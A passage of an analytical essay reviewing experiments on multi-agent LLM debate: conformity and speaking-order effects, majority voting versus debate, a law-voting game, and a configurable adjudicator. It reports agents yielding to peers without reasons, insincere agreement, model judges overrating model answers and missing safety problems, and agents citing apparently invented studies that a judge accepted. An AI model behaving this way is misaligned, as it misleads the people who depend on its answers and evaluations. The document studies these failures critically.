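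Finally, the models date from late 2025. Newer ones might do better, but two studies suggest that progress on other tasks does not necessarily carry over. Flechtner cites Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri (2025), who gave DRI surveys to 54 language models. The models averaged 0.18 and people 0.34, and newer or larger models did not consistently score higher. Jang and colleagues used models from 2026 and found that the models' personas were still too much alike. Two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of answers 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people.

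### Following norms and reasoning well

*Can LLMs deliberate?* introduced DelibSim and reports the same 1,980 runs, so its matching figures are not a replication. No other team appears to have repeated the comparison. Ashkinaze and colleagues came closer to isolating a single norm when they tested rational and emotional instructions in Plurals, but they measured whether readers could recognize the instruction in the agents' writing.

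An experiment on single norms could add one instruction at a time to the basic prompt. It would also need a placebo, such as a paragraph of the same length about clear writing, because a longer prompt may change agents' answers whatever it contains. If the instruction to engage with others' arguments improved the DRI and the placebo did not, the norm's content would be the likely reason.

Agents might still improve just by writing more about the topic. In Jang and colleagues' debates, between 35 and 50 percent of agents changed sides across six models. But when the same agents gave sealed monologues, without hearing one another, the groups ended up with nearly the same balance of opinion in five of the six models, so changing sides may not be a sign of open-mindedness. An experimenter could use the same method to test the normative prompt, running it with and without the other agents' speeches.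 If the norms helped equally in both cases, they would have improved solitary reasoning, which Kant's test already allowed for, and the discussion would have contributed nothing.

Even agents that listen to one another may respond to the wrong things, such as confidence or repetition. *Beyond Polarization* analyzes discussions among 617 people in 116 groups. The support that speakers expressed for a proposal predicted how their group's opinion would shift, and it did so more strongly when they justified their statements well. The novelty of an argument made no such difference. The same analysis of the agents' transcripts could test whether the normative prompt strengthens the link between good justification and changes of opinion.

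That link would still depend on a coder's idea of a good justification, so a planted argument allows a stricter test. Suppose every agent in the water debate receives the same records from the river gauge, and one agent argues that equal cuts will leave each household with enough water. The records support this claim in half of the debates and contradict it in the other half. The speeches are otherwise identical. Agents that follow reasons should be persuaded more often when the claim is true, and a norm that improves their reasoning should widen this difference. A norm that only makes them more agreeable would lead them to accept the claim more often whether or not it is true.

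The test works because the experimenter knows what is in the records. He could not plant a true and a false version of the premise that families who dug the channels have a prior claim to the water. He would have to decide whether that premise ought to persuade the agents before he could score their responses to it.

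## Experiments on equal turns and pressure to agree

Even without knowing whether a moral premise is true, an experimenter can keep its wording fixed and vary which agent presents it, when, and how many others repeat it. If agents accept the premise from one speaker and reject it from another, something other than the premise is influencing them. Rule 3.3, which bans coercion, should keep such influences out of a discourse.

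### What could coerce an agent

Agents have nothing to lose, so nobody can threaten them as the owner of the sluice threatens the farmers. But people also give in when nobody threatens them. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two ways a group influences its members. A person may treat the others' opinions as evidence (informational influence) or go along with the group to meet its expectations (normative influence). Language models learned from the writing of people who did both, so an agent may give in as a timid person would, even if it feels no fear.

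Treating opinions as evidence is often reasonable, as when surveyors measure the same field separately. Agreement among five copies of a language model is weaker evidence, because it is closer to one measurement reported five times.

Unequal influence does not always come from pressure, either. Rule 3.2 gives everyone a chance to speak, but it does not guarantee that everyone will be equally persuasive. Unequal influence is a problem only when it comes from something other than the arguments, so if the widow has the best argument, she should have more influence than the others.

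### A thousand everyday dilemmas

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, 2025) tested whether the turn-taking rule affects which agent prevails. They used stories from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one story, a 17-year-old refuses to spend time with a half-sister his father recently discovered. From 3,272 posts written in early 2025, they chose the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. For each story, the agents had to choose one of five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the story leaves out something essential.

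The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. In simultaneous debates, two agents each gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. In sequential debates, the agents spoke in a fixed order, so the second read the first one's verdict before giving its own. The agents were prompted to treat the correct verdict as most important and not to switch to an incorrect one just to reach consensus. Including additional runs on open-source models, there were more than 30,000 debates.

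The simultaneous debates went as follows:

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The agents had equal turns of up to two paragraphs per round, but GPT-4.1 had far more influence than its partners. Against Gemini, it changed its verdict in only six of 1,000 debates. GPT-4.1 also started with a strong preference, blaming only the other party in 79 to 85 percent of its first verdicts, compared with 51 to 56 percent for Claude and Gemini. The verdicts that GPT-4.1 and its partners agreed on had largely the same distribution as GPT-4.1's own.

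The sequential debates make it less likely that GPT-4.1 prevailed because it had better arguments. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90 percent of debates ended in agreement in the first round. If good reasons let GPT-4.1 hold out against Claude in simultaneous debates, it should have had the same reasons when it spoke second. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only 40 percent of debates ended in the first round. The two models agreed on 66 percent of dilemmas when neither could see the other's verdict, so Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its answer than without reading it. Gemini behaved like GPT-4.1, and about 90 percent of its debates ended in the first round when it spoke second.

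When all three models debated sequentially, they reached a consensus on virtually every dilemma, whereas simultaneous debates on the same dilemmas left 9 to 17 percent unresolved. The near-unanimity in the sequential debates therefore does not necessarily mean that the arguments were unusually convincing. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, the group blamed only the other party in over 70 percent of dilemmas, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

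### Inertia and conformity

To separate these effects, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the verdicts. It gives each possible verdict *v* a score, which depends on the language model *m*, the dilemma *d* and what the agents have said so far:

score(*v*) = θ(*m*, *v*) + φ(*d*, *v*) + α(*m*) · *own*(*v*) + γ₁(*m*) · *n*₁(*v*) + γ₂(*m*) · *n*₂(*v*)

The first two terms represent the language model's general bias toward a verdict and how well the verdict suits the dilemma. *Own*(*v*) is 1 if the agent chose *v* in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia, the agent's tendency to keep its verdict. *n*₁ counts how often *v* came up in earlier rounds, and *n*₂ counts how often it has come up in the current one. The two γ values measure conformity, the tendency to follow verdicts already given. The higher a verdict's score, the more likely the agent is to choose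 it.

An odds ratio shows how much each term multiplies the odds of a verdict:

| | Own previous verdict | Each mention in earlier rounds | Each mention in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

GPT-4.1 can appear stubborn under one turn-taking rule and compliant under another. Suppose it would otherwise choose each of two verdicts half the time. If the previous speaker in the same round chose one of them, the odds that GPT-4.1 chooses it too are 9.2 to 1, a probability of about 90 percent. If GPT-4.1 chose the other verdict in the previous round, its tendency to repeat its own verdict almost cancels this effect, and the odds fall to about 1.1 to 1, ignoring the smaller effect of earlier rounds. In a simultaneous debate, nobody speaks before it in the same round, so little counteracts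 that tendency.

DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the open-source models, had even more inertia than GPT-4.1 but was less likely to choose a verdict that another agent had just given. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen added an interaction between inertia and conformity to their statistical model, it fitted better and most of the estimates shrank, but the differences between the language models largely remained.

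The statistical model uses only the agents' verdicts, but the agents also explained each verdict, and one that followed its partner may have found the partner's explanation convincing. To look for signs of this, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label each explanation with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the two agents' values rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.4, where 1 means identical lists. It rose much less in debates without a consensus. But an agent that switches for any reason has to justify its new verdict, and the easiest way is to borrow from its partner's explanation. The agents' values also converged in sequential debates, where speaking order had a large influence, so shared values are weak evidence of persuasion.

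Some changes of verdict may have had nothing to do with the partner. All three models also judged every dilemma alone, three times. GPT-4.1's first verdict in a debate matched its solo verdict about 86 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent for Gemini. The solo and debate prompts differed, but Gemini's verdicts were evidently unstable even before its partner had argued with it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, changed its verdict in 45 percent of dilemmas but still did not agree with its partner in 28 to 31 percent.

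### Changing the instructions

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also tried different prompts in the simultaneous debates. Removing the section on goals, which included the warning against switching just for consensus, had no effect on how often agents changed their verdicts. This is discouraging for designers who hope to implement rule 3.3 by telling agents not to conform.

They then replaced the goals. One version made consensus as important as the correct verdict, and another told agents to put convincing their opponent first. The table shows the share of debates that ended without agreement:

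| Pair | Original prompt | Consensus equally important | Convince the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

When the prompt put more weight on consensus, every model changed its verdict more often. GPT-4.1 had the largest increase but remained the least flexible. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that consensus did not become more common, but their figures show fewer failures to reach it in both pairs that included GPT-4.1. A prompt can therefore produce more agreement without giving the agents new information about the dilemma.

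Agents were also tested with a prompt to emphasize empathy. The share of GPT-4.1's messages that appealed to empathy rose from 26 to 49 percent in debates with Claude, but the number of rounds and the rate of changed verdicts stayed much the same.

### Copies that drift together

Agents can also influence one another when they are copies of the same model. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models dilemmas in which a harmful act would benefit more people than it hurt. In the solo condition, a model rated the act once, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a consensus, and then each copy rated the act privately.

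The groups were more willing to accept the harm in personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to his death to save five. Their odds of rating the act above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times those of solo agents. The shift was about the same in groups of two and three. Solo agents had disapproved of these acts, with mean ratings between 2.66 and 3.56. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, where an agent might flip a switch instead of pushing someone. The estimates varied widely between models, and GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

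Human groups show a similar shift toward utilitarian judgments, which put the greatest total benefit first. Marta Rokosz and colleagues traced it to people becoming more sensitive to consequences when they decide together. Keshmirian and colleagues propose that language models shift for other reasons, which vary by model: some give moral rules less weight, and others become more impartial between strangers and people close to them. This explanation is less well established than the shift itself. The researchers report that impartiality rose when they pooled the models, but the estimates for five of the six models are negative. Elsewhere they describe negative estimates as increases, so it is unclear how to read the signs.

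One of their sample discussions suggests a simpler account. A parent must choose which of two children an enemy doctor will use in a deadly experiment, and the doctor will use both if the parent refuses. Two agents rate how acceptable it is to choose. The first agent opens by mentioning the coercion, the horror of choosing and the chance to save one child, and gives a rating of 2. The ratings in the next 11 messages are 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6. The second agent soon adds that the choice shows "moral resilience" and later that the parent may grow from the experience, but most messages praise the other agent's insight and repeat the same points. In private, one agent then raises its rating to 7 and the other stays at 6.

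The private ratings show that the agents were not merely agreeing in public, although each could see the full discussion when it gave its private answer. The rise from 2 to 6 is hard to attribute to the force of the better argument, because the main arguments had already been made when the rating was 2. This is only one discussion, but the speeches in general also became warmer. An automatic emotion classifier run by Keshmirian and colleagues labeled 12 percent of solo arguments as expressing approval, compared with 33 percent of arguments in groups. Such a classifier may not be able to tell whether an agent approves of the harmful act or of the previous speaker.

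The experiment cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of writing at length. The solo agents answered once and had no instruction to seek a consensus, while the group agents wrote six messages each before their private answers. A fairer comparison would have a solo agent write six messages too, like the sealed monologues that Jang and colleagues used for policy debates. If the solo agent drifted as far as the group agents, the cause would be the model's own repetition. If only agents in conversation drifted, one could test whether they were responding to one another's reasons or ratings.

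### Opinions with and without reasons

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran that kind of comparison on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Five agents running on GPT-4o answered each question separately. When they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, always starting from the same first answer:

1. It reconsidered without seeing the others.
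2. It saw the others' answers.
3. It saw the others' answers and their reasoning.

In 37 percent of 5,200 cases, agents changed their answer when reconsidering alone, without seeing anyone else's, so counting every change of mind as persuasion would greatly overstate it. In 960 of the other 3,277 cases (29 percent), the agent switched to another agent's answer without seeing the reasoning behind it. In about half as many cases (487), it switched only after reading the reasoning. These switches went from right to wrong slightly more often (166 cases) than from wrong to right (146).

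Hao and colleagues also varied what came with a wrong answer. A single other agent gave the same wrong answer in four ways. The table shows how often each model adopted it:

| What the other agent wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
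| The answer and a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

They chose questions on which GPT-4o was easy to mislead, so these rates would be lower in an ordinary debate. The differences between the rows are more informative. Text that merely looked like reasoning made GPT-4o easier to mislead but DeepSeek-V4-Flash more resistant. All three models responded most to an argument that addressed the question, which suggests that content affects their answers, although these arguments were also the longest texts.

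The number of supporters had an even larger effect. GPT-4o was right 5.6 percent of the time when none of the other four agents gave the right answer, 14.0 percent when one did, 61.2 percent when two did and 89.2 percent when three did. Following a majority can be sensible on a factual question, but in a moral debate, a designer who gives three of the five agents the same starting position may have decided the outcome in advance.

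An agent that gives in may also retain traces of its first view. Ni (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internal activity of four small models as they yielded to a unanimous majority. While stating the majority's answer, the models still represented the intermediate fact behind their original one. Examining internal activity is thus a way to look for insincere agreement without questioning the agent again. However, the models also represented the fact behind the majority's answer, so the result does not prove that they secretly disagreed.

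### Hidden labels and other remedies

An agent in a debate can usually tell which answer is its own because the prompt labels it. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed the labels, so an agent saw its own previous answer and another agent's without knowing which was which. They measured how often it chose each one after a disagreement. Since the agents were copies of the same model, neither source should have had an advantage on average.

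With labels, Qwen-32B adopted the other agent's answer to medical questions 80 percent of the time and kept its own 19 percent. Without labels, the figures were 51 and 49 percent. Labels shifted the balance toward the other agent's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. In most cases, removing them reduced switches from right to wrong answers more than switches from wrong to right. For Qwen-32B on the medical questions, the reductions were 64 and 15 percent.

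Hiding the agent's own answer can have the opposite effect. When Ni did this, the share of questions on which one model gave in to the majority rose from 8 to 89 percent. The findings are compatible because Choi and colleagues showed agents both answers, whereas Ni showed them only the majority's. GPT-4.1 likewise followed Claude when it had not yet written its own verdict. These results support having agents write opening statements before they read one another's, as the protocol for the water debate does, and keeping those statements in view, though some agents may then stick to what they wrote.

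An agent in a discourse has to answer questions about its own assertions, which it cannot do without labels showing which ones it made. A program could keep the labels during the discussion and remove them only when the agents reconsider their positions.

Instructions to think independently have a different weakness, which is that they can also keep agents from adopting correct answers. Hao and colleagues gave such an instruction to the agents most likely to adopt another's answer. Switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The instruction worked much better when the researchers used the correct answers to pick out agents that were right and at risk of giving in, but moral disputes have no answer key. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that debate can expose errors but can also suppress a correct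 minority.

Randomizing the speaking order gives every agent the same chance to go first. This is fair over many debates, but in any single debate the first speaker may still influence the others. Running the same debate in every order would be more informative, because a verdict that changes with the order depends on more than the arguments.

Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding a dissenting agent to keep a group from talking itself into a position, but they did not test this. In the closest evidence here, Sachdeva and van Nuenen prompted their agents to convince their opponents, which reduced agreement and made agents change their verdicts less. A single dissenter might do less damage than a whole group of advocates.

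### The same argument from anyone

A test of non-coercion could require that an argument have the same effect regardless of who gives it, when it comes in the debate, and how many agents repeat it. For example, an agent in the water debate might argue that equal cuts would leave the last household on the channel without enough to drink. The experimenter would insert this argument, in the same words, into many debates, varying whether the widow's agent or the upstream farmer's gives it, whether it comes early or late, and whether one agent or three make it.

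This gives eight versions. If about half the agents accept the argument, an experimenter needs roughly 1,600 runs on each side of a comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. Running each version 400 times would be enough, because every comparison can use all 3,200 runs.

An agent that ignored everyone would pass, so the test needs a second part. Replacing the argument with a bad one, or with general text of the same length, should make agents less likely to accept the conclusion.

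Who makes an argument, how many agents support it and when it comes can legitimately affect whether it is accepted. When the widow describes fetching water after dark, it matters that she did it herself. Three witnesses who saw different things provide better evidence than one, and some arguments make sense only after others. The test is therefore fair only for an argument that every agent can assess for itself, that does not depend on earlier arguments, and that the other agents repeat without adding information. The test would also miss a bias that training had given every agent, since the agents might then accept the argument equally often from any speaker and in any order.

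Researchers have run parts of this test:

| What changes | Experiment | Result | Why it is only a partial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is labeled as the agent's own | Choi and colleagues | Labels usually favored the other agent | Factual questions, and no comparison of different speakers |
| Who speaks first | Sachdeva and van Nuenen | First-round agreement of nearly 90% or 40%, depending on the order | Agents wrote new explanations in each debate |
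| The order in which an agent sees the others' answers | Hao and colleagues | Little effect | Factual questions |
| How many agents give the right answer | Hao and colleagues | Accuracy rose from 5.6% to 89.2% | Factual questions, where numbers can be evidence |
| Whether the text contains a relevant argument | Hao and colleagues | Relevant arguments had more effect than general text | Factual questions, and texts of different lengths |

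None of these experiments kept the wording of a moral argument fixed while changing its speaker, its position in the debate and its number of supporters. An experimenter could take one of Claude's explanations from Sachdeva and van Nuenen's published debates and show it word for word to GPT-4.1, before GPT-4.1 writes a verdict in half of the runs and afterwards in the other half. The experimenter could also attribute the explanation to one agent or to three, and compare each result with how often GPT-4.1 changes its verdict when it reconsiders alone.

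## How simulated debates decide which argument wins

Under the protocol for the water debate, the agents reach agreement only if all five accept the same rule. Many designers need a result even when the agents disagree, so they replace the better argument with another way of deciding the outcome. Some let the agents vote. Others appoint a language model as judge, or use one to predict which statement people would endorse.

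### Voting before and after a debate

In a typical multi-agent debate, the program takes a majority vote after the last round. The result may be accurate because the agents have corrected one another's mistakes, or simply because five answers are more reliable than one. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated these explanations. They had five agents answer each question independently and took a vote at once, then compared it with votes after two, three and five rounds of debate. They also varied who could read whose answers, which gave nine versions of the debate. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic:

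| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after the most accurate version of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Longer debates usually did worse. When every Qwen agent could read all the others, average accuracy fell from 73.8 percent after two rounds to 70.5 percent after five. Debate beat voting on some tests, such as commonsense questions, where Qwen scored 85.7 percent with debate and 83.0 percent with voting. Both models are small and dated. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, there was almost no difference between voting immediately and the best debates on the two tests tried.

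Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like the money of a gambler who bets on fair coin tosses. In the model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

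Suppose five agents each give the right answer a weight of 3 and the only wrong answer a weight of 2. Each then answers correctly with probability 3/5, or 0.6. If *c* of the five answer correctly in the first round, everyone's new probability of being right is

*p* = (3 + *c*) / (5 + 5)

When all five happen to be right, *p* rises to 0.8, and when only one is right, it falls to 0.4. On average three are right, which gives 0.6 again. The general theorem says that

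E[*p*(*i*, *t*)] = *p*(*i*, *t* − 1)

where *p*(*i*, *t*) is agent *i*'s belief in the right answer after round *t*, and the expectation is taken given everything up to the previous round. It holds if the agents whose answers *i* reads believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as *i* does. Individual debates may drift toward the truth or away from it, but there is no expected movement in either direction.

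A vote, by contrast, improves accuracy immediately. If five agents are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time. With 101 such agents, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. In the example above, one round of debate slightly lowers the accuracy of a five-agent vote, to about 67 percent, because the agents have all read the same first answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

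The agents in this model count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so the theorem describes what happens when reasons have no influence. It cannot show that reasons have no influence on real agents. Real agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, which is evidence that they resemble the model. Hao and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since agents who switched only after reading another's reasoning moved to a wrong answer about as often as to a right one. But good and bad arguments could also each have had strong effects that cancelled out.

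Debate was much more accurate when the program favored correct answers. Choi and colleagues tried a version that locked an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic rose from 50 to 68 percent. This requires the program to have the right answer already, so they also tried using the majority's answer instead. In one version, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers. In another, every agent had a 30 percent chance of adopting the majority's answer. With two rounds of debate, both versions averaged about 76 percent accuracy, more than ordinary debate but slightly less than a vote without debate.

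Voting is accurate in these examples because each agent is more likely to choose the right answer than any other. If training had inclined each agent to choose a wrong moral verdict 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of 101 agents would produce that verdict about 98 percent of the time. An experimenter would discover such an error in arithmetic by checking the answers, but a nearly unanimous vote on the drought rule among copies of a model might reflect a slight bias that they all share.

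### Agents that vote on one another's laws

In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), each agent proposes a law for a given problem, argues for it, and votes for one of the proposals, which may be its own. The agent whose proposal wins gets 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote earns 5 points each. The agents play five rounds and can see all earlier proposals, votes and scores. The problems concern AI regulation, for example who should be responsible for a collision involving a self-driving car.

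Hota and Jokinen ran groups of ten different open models through 24 games, or 120 rounds, 90 of which produced a winner. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds and Llama 2 won 16, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won only one each. Such large differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they show only which proposals the other models voted for. No legal expert assessed the laws. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge that they did not check whether the proposals really differed or just rephrased one another. If several agents proposed much the same law, the votes may have depended on the wording.

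The points give every agent a reason to get its own law adopted, whatever the law's merits, so the game rewards what Habermas called strategic action. Even so, most models in the mixed groups voted for their own proposal in only 15 to 33 percent of rounds. In groups of five copies of one model, some models voted for their own proposals much more often, and Llama 2 did so 87 percent of the time.

*NomicLaw* describes the agents as forming alliances and betraying trust. Part of the evidence is how often an agent voted for someone who had voted for it in the previous round. This happened in 16 percent of opportunities in the mixed groups and 45 percent in the groups of copies. An agent voting at random would return a given vote 10 percent of the time in the mixed groups, which had ten members, and 20 percent in the groups of copies, which had five. The mixed groups were not far above chance.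 The copies were well above it, but they may have kept voting for one another because they wrote similar laws and had the same preferences.

Another comparison depends entirely on group size. Hota and Jokinen report that votes made up 11 percent of the possible links in mixed groups and 25 percent in groups of copies, and they conclude that copies endorsed one another more densely. But each agent casts exactly one vote, so a group of ten always has 10 of 90 possible links, or 11 percent, and a group of five always has 5 of 20, or 25 percent.

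"Coalition" here means only the agents that voted for the winner in a given round, whether or not they agreed to act together. Agents in mixed groups joined or left this set between rounds 39 percent of the time. To test for vote trading, an experimenter could hide who wrote each proposal and who voted for whom. If agents still voted just as often for those who had voted for them, they would be responding to the proposals, but a drop would mean they had been rewarding their supporters, which is not a reason to think a law is good.

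### A judge with adjustable values

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) accept that debate adds little when a question has a known answer. They think it is more useful for "defeasible" questions, where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. In their program, CHAL (Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language), each agent sets out its position as a graph, the agents challenge parts of one another's graphs, and a separate adjudicator rules on every challenge.

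An agent builds its graph from the bottom up. Definitions support assumptions and evidence, which support claims, which support a thesis. The agent also lists open questions and the strongest objections it knows of. It gives each definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim a strength from 0 to 1, but none may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. Suppose the widow's agent cites records from the river gauge, and the records rely on a definition of "enough water" with a strength of 0.6. The records, and any claim based on them, can then have a strength of at most 0.6. If an opponent gets the definition reduced to 0.4, that limit falls to 0.4 too.

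The program calculates the strength of the thesis itself. In the default version, for *n* claims with an average strength of *s̄*,

thesis strength = *s̄* × *n* / (*n* + 1)

An agent can strengthen its thesis by adding a claim that is weaker than the average of its existing ones. Three claims with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 average 0.7, so the thesis gets a strength of 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.525. If the agent adds a fourth claim with a strength of 0.6, the average falls to 0.675, but the multiplier rises from 3/4 to 4/5, and the thesis gets 0.54.

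The multiplier is meant to reward broad positions. This is reasonable for a scientific theory, which gains credibility from several independent lines of evidence, but less so for a moral position that rests on one principle. A thesis with a single claim cannot score more than 0.5, even if the claim is certain. In the dispute over assisted dying, an opponent who argues only that intentional killing is wrong would therefore lose to a supporter with three claims of strength 0.7. The opponent could raise her score to 0.67 by splitting her claim into two that are just as certain, without giving a new reason.

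CHAL also requires every claim to come with at least one falsifiable prediction. A claim that waiting periods protect frail patients can meet this requirement, but the claim that killing is wrong in itself cannot, because it implies nothing observable. Moral theories based on consequences therefore fit this requirement better, even before the adjudicator assesses any arguments.

When one agent challenges another, the defender can refute the challenge, concede it or defer an answer. The adjudicator then gives both sides a score from 0 to 1 for logic and another for ethics, using a logical and an ethical system that the user has chosen. The program combines them:

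score = *w*(logic) × logic score + *w*(ethics) × ethics score

The user also sets the two weights, which add up to 1, and the lead that one side needs to win the exchange. In a debate about free will, one agent argued that people's feeling that they could have chosen otherwise is evidence that they really could have. Its opponent objected that the feeling might be a cognitive bias. The adjudicator gave the challenger 0.9 for logic and 0.5 for ethics, and the defender 0.3 and 0.8. It used equal weights, and a lead of 0.15 was enough to win. The other rows of this table apply different weights to the same scores:

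| Logic weight | Ethics weight | Challenger | Defender | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Challenge upheld |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Challenge upheld |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.60 | Unresolved |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Defense upheld |

The verdicts change the agents' positions. A defender that loses has to weaken part of its graph and record the objection. When a defender wins, the program raises the strength of what it defended by 0.02, up to a total of 0.15. After an unresolved exchange, the defender adds an open question. The weights therefore affect both who wins the current exchange and which claims survive into the next round.

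### Changing the adjudicator

Giovannelli and Kent tested how much the adjudicator matters by running the same debate with different weights. An "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debated whether free will exists for five rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini, since overtaken by newer models, played both agents and the adjudicator. The logical system combined deduction, the detection of informal fallacies, and Bayesian reasoning, which weighs evidence against how probable a claim was beforehand. The ethical system was a Kantian one based on duties. There were ten debates for each set of weights, all starting from the same two opening positions:

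| | Logic only | Equal weights | Ethics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates won by the Empiricist | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Debates won by the Supernaturalist | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Exchanges left unresolved | 7.8% | 11.8% | 73.2% |
| Empiricist's final thesis strength | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Supernaturalist's final thesis strength | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

An agent won a debate if it had the higher average score across all exchanges. The wins under "ethics only" add up to 11, presumably because one debate was a tie. With only ten debates per setting, the difference between 8 and 10 wins could easily be due to chance, but the reversal between the logic-only and ethics-only settings is hard to attribute to chance.

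The number of wins also overstates the reversal. Under the ethics-only adjudicator, almost three-quarters of exchanges had no winner, because most of them concerned evidence or definitions and had no ethical content to score. The Supernaturalist won most of these debates on the remaining exchanges alone. By CHAL's own measure, the two theses ended equally strong, at 0.52.

In some ethical verdicts, the adjudicator judged a factual claim by its moral implications. The Empiricist argued that brain activity predicts people's choices before they are aware of choosing. The ethics-only adjudicator gave this argument 0.1 and the opposing one 0.9, on the grounds that denying free will treats people as mechanisms. It did not assess the quality of the evidence. With equal weights, the adjudicator once wrote that the Empiricist had successfully answered an objection, but upheld the objection anyway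 because the Empiricist's position scored badly on respect for autonomy.

The logic-only setting was not neutral either. In one debate, the Supernaturalist assumed that people have a non-physical soul and gave this assumption a strength of 0.6, citing several philosophical arguments. The adjudicator ruled against it on the grounds that such entities were very improbable to begin with and the arguments supplied no empirical data. Many philosophers would agree, but the two agents disagreed partly about whether souls are improbable, and the adjudicator settled that question as if it were a matter of logic.

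Giovannelli and Kent acknowledge this dependence. They use "truth" to mean the most defensible position a debater can reach, and say that the adjudicator determines which position is most defensible under a given standard. They also warn that setting the ethics weight to 0 does not remove the values a model acquired in training. CHAL thus lets a user see how the choice of standard changes the outcome, much as a value-based argumentation framework does with a ranking of values, but it gives the user no reason to choose one standard over another.

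The experiment is narrower than the general claim that the adjudicator decides where a debate goes. It used one pair of opening positions, one ethical system and one question, about free will, which bears on morality but is not a moral norm. Giovannelli and Kent also ran debates on whether AI should have rights and whether genetically modifying future generations is ethical, but they ran each only once and did not vary the adjudicator.

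### What can mislead a judge

An adjudicator that weighs values as the user wishes can still be fooled. In one CHAL debate, the Supernaturalist asked how the Empiricist could tell unpredictable brain activity from measurement error. The Empiricist replied that "Doe et al. (2024)" had measured the error independently and found that it accounted for the unpredictable part. The adjudicator called this the required empirical justification and gave it 0.8 for logic. "Doe" is a conventional placeholder name, and the agents' lists of evidence contain several studies by Doe and by Smith, which suggests that the model invented them. The adjudicator could not look the study up. It assessed only whether such a study would answer the objection, and an invented study can always be described so that it does.

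Even without invented evidence, model judges tend to rate other models generously. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, cites CounselBench, a benchmark with 2,000 expert evaluations. Its model judges consistently overrated answers written by models and missed safety problems that the experts noticed. They also disagreed sharply with people about which passages of an answer were at fault. GPT-6-sol similarly rated its own agents generously in Jang and colleagues' policy debates.

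A judge's preference for its own style matters most when people write some of the speeches or the debaters run on different models. In CHAL, one model played every part, so this preference would not have given either side an advantage. But a judge with the same training as the debaters probably has the same blind spots, so it may miss an objection that neither of them raised.

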